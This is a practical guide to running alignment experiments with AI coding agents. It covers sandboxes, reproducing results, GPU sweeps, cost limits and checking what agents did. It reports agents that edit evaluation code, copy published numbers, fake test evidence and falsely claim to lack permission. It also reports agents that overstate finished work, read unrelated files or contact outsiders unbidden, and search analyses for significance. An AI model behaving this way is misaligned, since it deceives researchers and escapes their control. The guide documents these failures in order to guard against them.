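| Sandboxes | The agent has to build the whole set-up first, and sometimes alters the evaluation code | A working set-up with tests, where the agent may edit only certain files |
| Benchmarks | Nobody can tell whether the other tools help | Graded tasks, from printing the size of one layer's output to repeating a whole paper |

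They built prototypes of some of these, including guides written with Claude 3.7 and a sandbox for designing sparse autoencoders, which are networks that split a model's internal activity into more understandable parts. They did not measure whether the prototypes made agents more successful, and models have improved since then. They expected the tools to help safety research more than capabilities research, whose popular libraries models can already use.

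Gloaguen and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt the single-file package, because it also supplies general information in the hope that some of it helps. However, they did not test interpretability libraries, where agents may lack more of the basics. The package guide is more promising because it covers only things an agent has already got wrong.

Of the five, the strongest case is for the sandbox, because it works even if the agent ignores every instruction. The SPAR participants saw agents change evaluation code without being asked, sometimes while fixing an ordinary error such as data in the wrong shape, which made the scores too high or too low. The hypothetical team can get part of this protection in a few minutes by making the test questions and the scoring rule read-only for the agent.

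### Reproducing a known result

The team should reproduce a published case of emergent misalignment in an open model, using the original data and code, before it tries its own datasets. Otherwise, if it sees few unwanted answers, it can't tell whether the model is resistant or the script is broken.

Agents have made it much easier to reproduce published results, and Nadgir and colleagues measured by how much. They chose 20 papers, ten from machine learning and ten from the social sciences, and picked one published number from each to reproduce. Five of the researchers each attempted ten papers, five with an agent (Codex with GPT-5.4) and five with ordinary web searches and no generative AI. The group assigned papers and methods at random, except that nobody got a paper they had seen while the group was choosing the sample. Each session was limited to three hours.

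| Outcome | With the agent | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 25 | 25 |
| Exact match with the published number | 15 | 11 |
| Match within the tolerance | 3 | 4 |
| Failure | 7 | 10 |
| Failures due only to the time limit | 0 | 5 |

After adjusting for differences between papers and between evaluators, sessions without AI lasted 2.11 times as long as sessions with it. The standard error implies a 95% interval of roughly 1.6 to 2.8. The true factor is probably higher, because the time limit cut short five sessions without AI and none with it.

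The agents did not make the results more accurate. Excluding the five sessions that ran out of time, people matched the target in 15 of 20 sessions without AI and 18 of 25 with an agent. Problems in the papers may explain some failures, since nobody matched the published number for 2 of the 20 papers.

In 19 of the 25 sessions with an agent, the agent did all the work once the person had started it. By the study's count, agents at least partly overcame all but 2 of 114 obstacles, while people working alone left 11 of 60 unresolved.

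The evaluators' expectations could have affected how fast they worked, because they were also authors and knew when they had an agent. They chose papers whose code needed less than 45 minutes of computing, and the machine-learning papers had all won awards, which may mean they were better documented. The timings also don't measure what a person learns by doing the job by hand. Losing that knowledge would be serious for the invented team, because someone has to understand the original code well enough to change it.

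A larger test without human helpers supports the same conclusion. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, gave agents the data and code of 54 papers and 221 questions about their results. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 answered 93.4% of the questions correctly and got every question right for 78.0% of the papers. Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex scored 62.1% and 35.8%. Much of the gap came from Codex failing to get code running when a package was missing or a file path pointed to the original author's computer. These scores overstate what to expect in practice, since the benchmark includes only code that had given identical results in three manual runs, apart from ten questions where data or code were missing.

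Those ten questions hold a warning for anyone who uses reproduction as a check. Working from data and code alone, both agents recognised every time that they could not compute an answer. When they also had the published paper, Claude Code's accuracy on these questions fell to 63.3% and Codex's to 90.0%, because the agents tended to copy the number from the paper. Alizadeh and colleagues then combined the paper with a request to find the analysis that best matched the published result, and the scores were 70% and 60%. So for Claude Code, access to the answer was enough to do the damage. (With so few questions, these percentages are rough.)

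The team should therefore leave the published rate out of the agent's instructions and compare the numbers itself. It should also delete any stored outputs that came with the original code. In an earlier version of their benchmark, CORE-Bench, Nadgir and colleagues found 20 tasks that an agent could solve by a shortcut, such as reading an answer already in a file. A result the team obtained itself and never published is a better test, since it can't have been in any model's training data.

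Reproduction is easier than new work because the code exists and has worked at least once, and somebody has already chosen the dataset, the comparison and the measure. Most importantly, there is a known result to match, so mistakes are usually easy to notice. The obstacles are mostly technical. Nadgir and colleagues counted 122 in the agents' sessions, of which 74 arose during setup, 40 while running the code and only 8 while extracting or reporting results. The hardest mistakes in a new experiment are different, because code can run perfectly and still measure the wrong thing. An agent that reproduces a paper in an hour may therefore not design the follow-up equally well.

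### One tiny run

After reproducing the known result, the team runs a small version of its own experiment through all the scripts, using the smallest model, one dataset, one seed, 20 training examples and ten test questions. Without this test, the team would find a bug in the last script, such as scoring code that can't read the stored answers, only after hours of training, and possibly in all 60 runs.

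A commenter on Hughes and Perez's guide advises researchers to estimate a run's cost and speed beforehand and compare the estimate with the first minutes of the run. A large gap often means that the program is using the wrong device or not using its stored answers. The commenter also recommends putting steps that might crash as early in the script as possible. If training fails on its first step after two minutes of text preparation, testing each fix takes another two minutes.

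One agent in Nadgir and colleagues' study ran such a test unprompted. The paper's code trained 40 models, and the agent estimated from a small trial that the full job would take more than ten days. It paused and asked what to do, and the person had it use models that the paper's authors had already trained.

The tiny run is also the time to look at the data, because the common fine-tuning mistakes on the commenter's list are mostly errors that don't crash the run. One is leaving out the marker that ends an answer, so the model never learns to stop. Another is ignoring the model's own conversation format, which can make it look incompetent even before training. A third is taking the first hundred examples of an ordered dataset, which gives an unrepresentative sample.

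The tiny run cannot answer the research question. If the fine-tuned model gives no unwanted answers, the team has learned only that its code runs. The commenter considers fine-tuning on fewer than 1,000 examples uninformative and recommends trying several learning rates, since a rate that is too low leaves the model almost unchanged.

### Building the new experiment

The team now has a version that reproduces a known result, and it should build the new experiment by changing that version in small steps. It swaps in the first small model, then the first new dataset, then adds the seeds. It reruns the known case after each change to the shared code. If the rate of unwanted answers in that case moves by more than the usual variation between seeds, the last change broke something. If the team changes everything at once and gets a surprising number, it won't know which change caused it.

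Agents sometimes rewrite existing code instead of repairing it. When the original code failed on CORE-Bench tasks, agents that found the cause and made a targeted repair succeeded 95.2% of the time, while those that abandoned the code and rewrote it succeeded 67.8% of the time. Agents may rewrite more often on hard tasks, which could explain some of the gap, but the gap was just as large on the 26 tasks where both approaches occurred. Teams can therefore use the instruction file to ask the agent to repair existing code and get permission before replacing it.

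A trusted version also lets the agent work alone for longer. Anthropic's *Long-Running Claude for Scientific Research* (2026) lists debugging against a reference implementation among the jobs that may take days and need a person only occasionally.

Some of this code needs closer checking than the rest. The researcher in the account of working with Opus 4.8 looks for major errors in exploratory work and checks a result thoroughly only when something else comes to depend on it. For experiments that are hard to follow, the agent also writes a single file that reproduces the main result, which a person can read from top to bottom and run. The invented team could ask for such a file before it starts the 60 runs. One member would then read how a training example gets from the dataset into the model, and how an answer becomes a score, without searching through five scripts.

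## Running sweeps and several agents at once

After testing its scripts, the hypothetical team has 60 fine-tuning runs to do. Doing them by hand means starting jobs, checking on them every hour, restarting the ones that crash, and copying numbers into a spreadsheet. An agent can do almost all of this, but the team still has to decide how much to spend, how many agents to run at once, and what those agents may access or change while nobody is watching.

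### How an agent runs a sweep

The agent begins with the job list, a table with one row per run. Each row names the model, dataset and seed, and has empty columns for the status, the type of machine, the version of the code, the result and the folder with the raw answers. Because all 60 rows exist before the first run starts, a run that never finishes shows up as a row with no result.

SkyPilot, which makes an open-source tool for launching jobs on rented or shared machines, published a test in which Claude Code used 16 GPUs overnight to try to improve the training script of a small language model. Every run used the same short job file, which named the type of GPU, the software to install and the command to execute. The agent launched jobs in the background so it could start the next one immediately, and it queued more behind those already running. Each job ended by printing either its score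 or a crash notice, and the agent collected these lines from the logs. In eight hours it submitted about 910 runs, of which about 700 gave valid results. The rest had crashed or were still in the queue.

Roughly two in five GPU training jobs on large production clusters fail, according to *GPUAlert* (Agarwal and Ekbal, 2026), and the person running the job often finds out only when they reconnect hours later. Short runs of a tested script on one GPU should fail less often, but something still has to monitor them.

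An ordinary program can monitor a training run in place of a language model. In *Deep Researcher Agent* (Zhang, 2026), a program checked every 15 minutes that the training process was alive and the GPU busy, and copied the last 50 lines of the log. The system called the model only when the run ended. Before each launch, the agent also had to complete a dry run, typically two training steps. This stopped 18% of planned experiments, and fewer than 3% of the launched ones then crashed, though these are one author's figures for his own system on four projects. Zhang estimates that an agent that polls every five minutes would cost $1.60 a day, against $0.08 to $0.16 for his system. Both amounts are trivial next to a GPU bill, so the better reason to use a program is that hours of status messages don't pile up in the text the model has to read before each decision.

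On a shared research cluster, an agent can be inactive while its job runs. In two test workflows in *Diamond Agent* (2026), a coding agent submitted a training job, stopped, and resumed with a list of the results when the job finished.

*Automating ML for Science* (2026) gives its agents a sensible rule for failed runs. They may fix the bug and rerun, or rewrite a broken implementation of a sound idea, but they may abandon the run only if they can state why the idea can't work. The hypothetical sweep needs an additional rule, because some repairs change the experiment. If a run exhausts the GPU's memory, the agent might halve the batch size (the number of examples the model sees per training step) for that run alone, and then one condition differs from the others in more than its dataset. The same instructions tell agents to raise the batch size or use a larger model when GPU memory is idle,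 which makes sense for getting the best possible score but would spoil a comparison. The team should let the agent restart a run with identical settings, and require a person's approval for anything else.

Restarting loses less work if the script saves checkpoints, copies of the model partway through training. *1GC-7RC* (2026), a test of agents on seven research tasks with one GPU and a fixed time limit, reports two runs by the model Qwen that ended with no usable checkpoint. In one, the agent found its bug and wrote three replacement scripts, but none finished before time ran out.

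The columns for machine and seed are useful too. In SkyPilot's test, 13 of the GPUs were H100s and 3 were the faster H200s. Every run lasted five minutes, so the H200s completed about 9% more training steps, and identical settings scored better on them. The agent worked this out from the results and started screening ideas on the H100s and confirming the best ones on the H200s. The invented team avoids this problem by training on a fixed number of examples.

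Chance can mislead as much as hardware can. Lambda's *What happens when Claude Code gets an experiment tracker* describes 468 experiments over two and a half days, in which Claude Code looked for prompts and settings that would let Google's Gemma 4 play a Tetris-like game. Early on, the same configuration scored 7 and then 3. The agent began repeating each idea several times and comparing medians, which it could do because every result went into one ranked table. The best score was 16, but the best of hundreds of noisy runs tends to overstate how well its configuration performs.

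### What the sweep costs

Each run takes half an hour on one GPU. At an assumed price of $2.50 per GPU-hour (SkyPilot gives about $2 for an H100), the 60-run sweep costs 60 × 0.5 × $2.50 = $75. Now suppose the team moves to a larger model, and each run takes three hours on eight GPUs.

| | Half an hour on one GPU | Three hours on eight GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours per run | 0.5 | 24 |
| GPU-hours for 60 runs | 30 | 1,440 |
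| Bill | $75 | $3,600 |
| Waiting time with 16 GPUs | 2 hours | 90 hours |
| One more seed for all 12 conditions | $15 | $720 |
| Repeating the sweep after a bug | $75 | $3,600 |

A run that takes six times as long on eight times as many GPUs costs 48 times as much. The waiting time grows almost as fast, from a couple of hours to nearly four days.

If people read 50 answers from each run at ten seconds apiece, they need a little over eight hours whether the runs are small or large. The GPUs finish the small runs in two hours, so reading time is the limit and more GPUs would not help. The large runs take four days, so compute is the limit. Renting 80 GPUs instead of 16 would cut the wait to 18 hours for the same $3,600, if a provider has them available. For a team on a small grant, that cost may decide how many experiments it can run in a year.

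Published tests also differ in how much compute each experiment uses. SkyPilot's 910 runs used about 128 GPU-hours. Modal, a company that rents out computing, let Claude Code work unattended for 15 hours on a different training challenge, and the agent ran 113 experiments using 238 GPU-hours. Modal's experiments therefore used about 15 times as much compute on average as SkyPilot's, and its agent ran far fewer of them in nearly twice the time.

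The agent's model calls add to the GPU bill, and their cost varies widely. SkyPilot estimates that its overnight run used about $9 in model calls, on top of less than $300 for GPUs. Lambda spent roughly $1,200 on model calls because it ran Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest reasoning setting and the agent reasoned at length between half-hour games. An agent like Lambda's could easily cost more than the GPUs in the $75 sweep. In the $3,600 sweep, extra reasoning before a launch is usually worth paying for.

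A team should run an expensive sweep in stages. It could run one seed of each condition first, for $720 and 18 hours on 16 GPUs, and read the answers before it pays for the other four seeds. If the scoring rule turns out to be broken, the team will have spent only a fifth of the budget. The team should write down beforehand what results would make it stop, since a condition may look uninteresting after one seed only by chance.

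### Several agents at once

The 60 runs can go in parallel because none depends on another's result, and work can be split among several agents when the same is true of their tasks. While one agent watches the sweep, a second can write the plotting code and a third can check whether a cheaper model scores answers as well as an expensive one. A fourth agent could not start interpreting the results until the runs produce them.

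Each agent needs its own copy of the code. If a second agent tidies the scoring script during a sweep, early runs use the old scoring rule and later ones use the new rule. The table then shows a difference between datasets that really comes from the change in scoring. Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code, can give every agent a separate working copy, and a person merges the finished changes. Lambda's agent gave each of its 90 ideas a branch (a pinned version of the code) and ran several experiments on it.

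Sutro Group's *Tooling* describes a full set-up for running several agents at once. The group's experiments include measuring how much energy different learning methods use. A person writes three files: instructions for the project, a list of the group's discoveries so far, and a protocol that requires one hypothesis per experiment and a baseline to compare it with. A lead agent reads the files, surveys the possible approaches and starts sub-agents in parallel. Each gets one approach, a template and some shared code, and none can see what the others find. Their results go into the list of discoveries, which the lead agent reads before the next round.

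Isolating the sub-agents stops an early success from drawing them all to the same approach, but two of them can spend a round on the same dead end. A bug in the shared code affects every experiment. The group has a command that reruns all 14 of its stored experiments in 0.28 seconds and compares the results with the recorded baselines, which should catch many of the errors from a bad change to that code.

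The group says this set-up let it run 16 experiments in a few days. The limit was probably the time needed to specify experiments and understand their results. It can't have been compute, because a run took less than two seconds. The group doesn't say how long the same work would have taken without agents.

The shared log matters more as the work gets longer. Zhang's agent keeps a project brief of up to 3,000 characters, which a person writes and the agent can't change, and a log of up to 2,000 characters that drops its oldest entries. This keeps every call short, but the log holds only the 15 most recent decisions, so the agent can lose track of why it rejected an idea and try it again. A small team can keep a short summary for the agent to read every time and a complete log for it to search. Each log entry needs the question, what changed, the result with its spread across seeds, and where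 the raw answers are. The log should also include failed ideas.

A lighter approach is to give agents separate small questions. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Code research projects with async coding agents like Claude Code and Codex*, described starting two or three such projects a day, often from his phone. He writes a few paragraphs, an agent works on a remote server, and he checks back about ten minutes later. He keeps the projects in one repository, separate from his other code, with a folder for each. It held 13 projects after two weeks. In one, an agent compared seven programs for formatting text, six of which it had found itself, and charted their speed.

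Willison reasons that invented facts do less harm here because the agent has to run the code, and code that works shows that something is possible. He adds that a failed attempt doesn't show that it's impossible. One of his agents gave up because a step would take too long, and the project succeeded after he told it to carry on. Working code can answer plenty of an alignment team's questions, such as whether a library can read the internal activity of a newly released model, but it doesn't settle whether a dataset causes emergent misalignment.

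He also says that he hasn't reviewed the reports in much detail, and he calls them "slop" for that reason. Skipping that review keeps his own time commitment small. A team that intends to publish has to do the reviewing, which limits concurrency, the number of agents one person has working at the same time. If an agent works for *w* minutes and then needs a person for *r* minutes, that person can keep at most (*w* + *r*)/*r* agents busy. With 40 minutes of work and 10 of review, the limit is five agents, and it leaves no time for anything else. METR has linked concurrency to the time people save, but agents beyond this limit sit idle waiting for review, or the person starts to skim.

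### Trying each idea once

Cheap agents can also implement the same experiment more than once. Suppose the invented team wants to test a way of preventing emergent misalignment, for example by mixing harmless examples into the training data. An agent implements it, the rate of unwanted answers doesn't fall, and the team drops the idea. But the team has tested only one implementation, in which the agent made dozens of choices that the idea left open, such as how many harmless examples to add and in what order.

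Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) measured how much such choices matter in *The Implementation Lottery*. They wrote descriptions of ideas for improving a classifier, such as filtering the input features or stopping training early, and had agents independently implement each one many times from the same description. The study covers 3,048 programs on 31 tasks with tabular data. In its largest round, agents wrote five programs per idea for choosing between ideas and another twelve as a reference, and the final scores averaged three seeds per program.

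One idea was to give the classifier products of pairs of features. Three programs that implemented it changed accuracy by +2.16, +0.43 and −1.73 percentage points against the baseline, so a team that tried only one could have concluded that the idea helped, made little difference or hurt. The test set had only 231 items, and the best and worst programs were nine correct answers apart. Another idea gave 56% accuracy in one program and 17% in another. The less accurate program had stopped training at a low cap on iterations, among other differences.

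In the largest round, accuracy varied by about 1 point (one standard deviation) between programs for the same idea, and by about 0.45 points between seeds of the same program. Extra seeds therefore address the smaller source of variation. With *J* programs and *K* seeds for each, the variance of the estimated score is

σ_M²/*J* + σ_R²/(*J* × *K*)

where σ_M is the spread between programs and σ_R the spread between seeds. One program with five seeds leaves an uncertainty of about 1.02 points. Five programs with one seed each leave 0.49, for the same number of training runs.

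These differences often changed which idea looked best. For each task, the researchers picked the best idea using one program per idea, then compared it with the best idea according to a separate set of programs. The two picks differed 25.5% of the time when agents worked with a few capped model calls, and 19.1% when they worked in an open session. Averaging five programs per idea lowered these figures to 17.4% and 12.3%. Ties between ideas account for some of the disagreement, particularly in the capped setting.

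However, picking the wrong idea did little harm. In the main tests, ideas chosen by averaging five programs were not clearly more accurate than ideas chosen using a single program, presumably because the ideas that swapped places were often close to each other. Selecting the best program did exaggerate the chosen idea's gains. That program beat the baseline by 0.48 points in the capped setting and 0.80 in the open one, but new programs for the same idea beat the baseline by only 0.10 and 0.35. Most of that gap came from a few tasks, and on the typical task it was close to zero.

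All of this evidence comes from small classifiers, mostly with code written by one family of language models. Fine-tuned language models may vary more between seeds, so the invented team shouldn't give up its five seeds because of these numbers. But a team that tries each idea once should treat a good result as evidence about that program, and a bad result as weak evidence against the idea. A second agent that hasn't seen the first script can write another from the same specification before the team drops a promising idea or builds a paper on it. Running one seed of all 12 conditions with the new script costs $15 in the cheap case. Where it costs $720, the team would save this check for its main result.

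### Limits for unattended runs

The most likely accident is leaving GPUs running after a sweep ends. If the $75 sweep finishes at eight on Friday evening and nobody shuts down the 16 GPUs until nine on Monday morning, the idle time costs 61 hours × 16 GPUs × $2.50 = $2,440. A launcher that restarts every crashed job can be similarly expensive, because a job with a bug in its last step will fail repeatedly all night at full price.

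Telling the agent to be careful with money doesn't prevent this. The limits should sit where a mistake by the agent can't affect them, such as in the provider's account settings or the job scheduler. For the cheap sweep they could look like this:

| Limit | Setting | Accident it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Spending cap | $120 for GPUs and $30 for model calls | Endless restarts |
| Parallel jobs | 16 | A loop that launches the list twice |
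| Time per run | 90 minutes | A frozen job that keeps its GPU |
| Retries | Two per run, with the same settings | A bug that no restart can fix |
| Stop rule | Pause if 3 of the first 10 runs fail | A fault common to all 60 runs |
| Shutdown | Machines switch off when the queue is empty | The idle weekend |

When several cycles in a row produce nothing useful, Zhang's system waits longer between attempts, up to 30 minutes. This slows the waste but doesn't stop it, so a team still needs the cap.

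Agents' access to credentials and files also needs limits, because agents tend to keep going when something ordinary breaks. *Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026) gave agents simple tasks and simulated everyday errors, such as a missing file or a website that refused further requests. In 64.9% of 2,000 runs with such an error, the agent did something unsafe of medium or high severity, like reading files unrelated to the task or contacting outsiders. In half of those cases it didn't tell the user. Sweeps run into the same kinds of errors, but the rate in ordinary overnight work is probably much lower, because the simulated errors often made the task impossible as set and most of the runs used GPT-5 or other models that newer ones have since overtaken.

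One accident happened while the researchers were still setting up the study. They asked an agent for a text file from a colleague's website, but the file wasn't there. The agent kept searching and read every text file in the colleague's public code repositories. One contained a well-known AI safety benchmark that includes requests for dangerous information. OpenAI blocked the account, and the university's administration and campus security eventually became involved.

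An alignment team keeps files like that on purpose. If an unattended agent reads them through a shared account, a block would stop all three people's work. The agent should therefore have its own account and key, with access only to the datasets for this sweep. It doesn't need access to anyone's email, or permission to publish or change the test questions.

*Agent Stack for ML Training Lifecycle* (2026) describes a system in which agents work in isolated environments and launch training jobs that can read the training data but not alter it. The system keeps the experiment history outside the agent, so a restarted agent can pick up where the last one stopped. When a task needs a person, the system alerts the team by chat and pauses the task without holding GPUs. Willison, by contrast, gives his agents full internet access, which is reasonable because their repository contains nothing sensitive.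 A machine that holds a team's unpublished results and API keys should be limited to a list of permitted sites.

A pause rule works only if somebody reads the alert. If the sweep stops at 2 a.m. and nobody checks until 9, the team loses seven hours. The cheap sweep would take only two hours, so the team could run it during the day. The expensive one will run through at least three nights, so it is worth agreeing beforehand who will keep a phone on.

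## Analysing results and checking what the agent did

When the hypothetical team's sweep ends, the job list has 60 filled rows, and the agent has probably added a summary. Suppose the agent reports that fine-tuning on code with security holes raised the rate of unwanted answers from 1% to 6%, and that the other three datasets had little effect. The team could paste this into a draft within minutes, but the same agent wrote the scripts, ran them and summarised the results, so a single misunderstanding could affect every step and the summary would still read well.

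### What the agent offers as proof

When asked for evidence, an agent may fake it. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, the programmer Dan Luu describes asking Codex in 2025 which change had introduced a user interface bug. After several impossible answers, Codex named a plausible change and claimed to have confirmed it with a test. Luu asked for a video recorded in the normal test environment. Codex falsely claimed that it lacked permission and recorded one in a separate automated browser instead. The video showed the feature working before the change and failing after it. Luu repeated the steps by hand and found that Codex had set up that browser to produce the failure.

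The video was convincing because Codex controlled everything in it. If the invented team asked its agent for ten typical unwanted answers and read only those, it would also see only what the agent chose, so someone has to open the files that the sweep wrote.

Luu's story is a single incident with a model that newer ones have overtaken, but researchers with more recent tools have had similar trouble. Li, Rubinsteyn and colleagues, in *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI*, a field report that OpenAI published in July 2026, collected eight projects in which agents repaired, sped up or rewrote scientific software, mostly for biology. Some of the new programs were far faster. RustQC, which does the work of 15 tools for checking genetic sequencing data, processed one large dataset in under 15 minutes instead of more than 15 hours. (These gains are in how fast the finished software runs.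 For the human time saved, there are mostly the contributors' impressions.)

In seven of the eight projects, people had to decide whether the output was correct, because an agent's claim to have finished was not reliable evidence. The agents changed numerical defaults and silently skipped cases, and the output still looked plausible. In the eighth project, a mechanical comparison was enough because the new program had to produce exactly the same bytes as the old one. Philip Ewels, who led RustQC, called agents "eloquent, convincing, and confidently wrong in ways that are easy to miss", according to The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software*.

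OpenAI sells coding agents, the contributors wrote up their own projects, and Li and colleagues did not reproduce every benchmark. These factors all favour flattering results, so the speed gains deserve some scepticism. The finding that agents misjudged their own work is more believable for the same reason.

### Read the raw answers

A team can check its results in five steps. The first is to read the raw answers and look for mistakes in how the script scored them, because every later number depends on those scores.

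In alignment research, a scoring mistake can easily look like a discovery. Liu's *The Engineering Foundations in Empirical AI Safety* describes a script that recognises a refusal by the word "cannot", so a model that answers "I will not help you" looks unsafe. Liu also imagines an experiment on preventing reward hacking in which a bug keeps the reward at zero, so the model behaves randomly and the researcher concludes that the prevention worked. The invented team could make a similar mistake if its script counted empty answers as harmless, because a model that gave empty answers after fine-tuning broke it would look very safe.

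The team should read flagged and unflagged answers separately. Suppose each run produces 400 answers, so the five runs of the condition with the 6% rate produce 2,000, of which the script flagged 120. At ten seconds each, one person can read all 120 in 20 minutes. The team should also read a random sample of the other 1,880. If someone reads 100 of them and finds no unwanted answers, up to 3% of the unflagged answers could still be unwanted (with 95% confidence), and the true rate could be almost 9% instead of 6%. Reading 300 takes 50 minutes and, if none are unwanted, lowers that limit to 1%.

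### Plant a known answer

The team should then test whether its scripts can find an effect whose size it already knows. It takes 400 answers from an original model, replaces 20 harmless ones with unwanted answers that a team member wrote, and runs the file through the scoring and analysis. The reported rate of unwanted answers should rise by five percentage points. The team also submits the original model's unedited answers under the name of a fine-tuned model, and the analysis should find no difference between the two. These tests catch code that would report much the same result whatever the models did, for instance because it always loads the same file.

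The best example of why this matters is one of the eight projects in the field report. Andrew Bai and Andrew Ho had GPT-5.2 rewrite bayesm, an R package for statistical models of consumer choice, in the faster language Rust. This took them less than five hours of prompting, much of it spent typing "continue". On their main test, the new version ran 2.3 to 9.5 times faster, and its estimated averages matched the original's within a limit that Bai and Ho had set.

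The agent then added two extensions, and neither was correct at first. One was a rewrite of bayesm.HART, a related package that uses decision trees. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.991 with the original's, but the averages for 11 of 14 coefficients were outside the limit, and the rewrite ran 3.6 times slower. The agent had replaced a rule that adapts to each coefficient with one fixed number, and had reused a routine that was slow on this kind of problem.

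The other extension was a new sampler, an algorithm that estimates a model by drawing many plausible values for its parameters. The code supplied one divided by a variance where it needed the variance itself. The error had no visible effect on models whose parameters had similar spreads, but on a model with uneven spreads the sampler failed to converge. Comparing averages did not reveal another bug, which Bai and Ho found with simulation-based calibration. They drew a true parameter value at random, simulated data from it, ran the sampler on those data, and recorded where the true value ranked among the sampler's draws. Over hundreds of repetitions, a correct sampler produces evenly distributed ranks, but these ranks were skewed to one side. After the repairs the ranks were even, and the HART rewrite was 2.6 times faster than the original.

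Planted answers therefore have to vary as much as real ones. If all 20 of the team's planted answers are blatant, the script can pass the test and still miss subtle cases.

A failed check may also mean that the check is wrong. In HelixForge, another of the eight projects, an audit raised a false alarm because of how it sampled the data, and the agents then changed the program, which had been fine. So when a check fails, a person should find out whether the check or the program is wrong before the agent edits anything.

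### Recompute the main number

Even if every score is right, the agent's script that turns the scores into a table can match a row to the wrong model or read an old file. To catch this, someone recomputes the 6% from the stored scores without using the script, since rerunning it would repeat any mistakes. A spreadsheet is enough for one condition.

Luu saw an analysis of computing resources by Claude Opus 4.8, at its highest reasoning setting, that had a single task using 514% of the available resources. He considers every agent-led analysis he has seen "completely bogus", though he still finds that agents save him a lot of time once he corrects them. A reader can tell that 514% is wrong, but could easily miss an error such as 6% where the correct figure is 2%. Liu gives a more ordinary example, in which a researcher takes a file named results_final_v2.csv for the latest output, though it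 comes from a run three weeks earlier, before an important bug fix.

The comparison should cover each condition separately. The two versions of the table can be highly correlated even when individual cells contain large errors, as happened with the HART rewrite.

### Have a fresh agent review the code

Agents that submit code usually attach an explanation of what it does and why. Reviewers who read the explanation tend to accept the stated intention, which makes their review less independent. Researchers at the University of Oxford and the nonprofit SaferAI raise this problem in an analysis of how AI laboratories oversee their own coding agents, according to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code*. The researchers used the laboratories' public descriptions and did not measure how much explanations influence reviewers. But Alizadeh and colleagues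 saw something similar in agents, which tended to copy a published number when they had the paper.

The review therefore needs a new session with an agent that gets the specification, the code and the raw answers, but not the summary or the expected result. An agent asked whether the code is correct is likely to say yes, so it is better to have it list what the code does step by step and have a person compare the list with the specification. This catches code that runs without errors but carries out a different experiment from the one specified. For instance, the script might add an instruction to every question for the fine-tuned models but not for the original models. Recomputing the 6% would not reveal this, because 6% is the correct rate for the stored answers.

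Luu found that having independent agents repeatedly check an alleged bug substantially reduced false alarms. Agents with different assigned roles, including a contrarian, did better still for the same time or money. His experiments were informal and were about finding bugs, but a team can try this kind of review with little time or money.

A second copy of the same model may share the first copy's blind spots. The Oxford and SaferAI researchers warn that these blind spots build up over months, as agents and reviewers judge new work against earlier agent-written code and tests. Using another company's model as the reviewer should help. When one of the groups in the field report moved its immunology software to PyTorch, Claude Code and Codex took turns as developer and reviewer.

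The team can also test the reviewing agent by putting five deliberate errors into a copy of the code, such as a length limit that cuts off training examples, and counting how many it finds. If it finds only two, its failure to find errors in the real code is weak evidence that the code is correct.

### Rerun from a clean copy

The last step catches results that depend on something outside the project's recorded code, such as a leftover file, a hand-edited dataset, or a particular version of a library. Liu notes that an agent may install the latest libraries without recording their versions. If the libraries' default settings change months later, the same code can give a different result.

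The team starts a fresh machine, downloads the recorded version of the code and data, and installs only the libraries on the project's list. It then redoes the whole analysis from the stored answers, which should reproduce the table exactly. It also repeats one training run, which costs $1.25 in the cheap version of the sweep and $60 in the expensive one. GPU calculations can differ slightly even with the same seed, so the retrained model may not match the original exactly, but its rate should lie within the spread of the other seeds.

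A clean rerun on the same data can't show whether the code works on other data. Suyash Shringarpure of OpenAI, who had GPT-5.5 speed up the genome assembler hifiasm, therefore tested the promising versions from a clean copy on data the agent had not used in development. Early proposals had relied on tricks such as fixing the size of a data structure to suit the small development dataset. The best version cut running time by 25.1% on the held-out synthetic data and 14.7% on real human data. The invented team could similarly hold back 50 test questions until this point.

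### Twelve conditions and one false positive

Suppose the 6% survives all five checks. It may still be a product of chance. The team compares each of its 12 conditions with the same model before fine-tuning and calculates a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if fine-tuning had no effect. By convention, a p-value below 5% counts as significant. If none of the datasets has any effect, each comparison still has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing, and for 12 independent comparisons the chance that all of them do is

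0.95^12 = 0.54

The team therefore has a 46% chance of at least one false positive and about a 12% chance of two or more. On average, it would get 0.6 false positives. The 12 comparisons are not quite independent, because four datasets share each original model, so these figures are approximate.

The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons (the Bonferroni correction). Each p-value then has to be below 0.42%, which keeps the chance of any false positive under 5%. In an ordinary t-test on only five seeds, the average then has to be 5.9 standard errors from the original model's rate instead of 2.8, so the team could easily miss a real effect.

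An agent may accidentally avoid this obstacle by treating the 2,000 answers in a condition as independent. They come from five training runs, and answers from the same run tend to resemble each other. Suppose the original model gives unwanted answers 5% of the time, and fine-tuning changes nothing on average but moves individual runs up or down by about 2 points. Treating the answers as independent gives a standard error of 0.49 points, but the real one is 1.02. The test would then find a significant difference about 35% of the time instead of 5%, and at least one false positive would be nearly certain across 12 conditions. The test should instead use the rate of unwanted answers in each run, which gives five numbers per condition.

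### When the agent chooses the analysis

A person might try three or four versions of the sweep analysis by hand, while an agent can try hundreds in an hour. With three cut-offs for the score, two ways of handling empty answers and three subsets of the test questions, the 12 comparisons become 216.

| Independent analyses, no real effect | Chance of at least one p-value below 5% | Typical smallest p-value | Bonferroni threshold |
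|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 50% | 5% |
| 12 | 46% | 5.6% | 0.42% |
| 72 | 98% | 0.96% | 0.069% |
| 216 | over 99.9% | 0.32% | 0.023% |

The 216 analyses reuse the same answers, so they are far from independent and the last row overstates the problem. But they include the original 12, so the chance of a false positive is still at least 46%. The lowest p-value among them might well be 1%, which looks like solid evidence to a reader who doesn't know about the other analyses.

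*Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) tested how agents use their freedom to choose an analysis. It simulated a trial of an employment programme with 2,000 participants in which the programme had no effect. The agents could choose among nine outcomes at two points in time, restrict the sample and change the regression. When the prompt asked for a compelling, defensible finding, four frontier agents reported a significant result between 54% and 98% of the time, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 54% and GPT-6.1-Sol at 88%. Testing each outcome at each point in time and picking the best result would give a significant finding 60% of the time if the 18 tests were independent, so some of the agents probably tried many more analyses than these.

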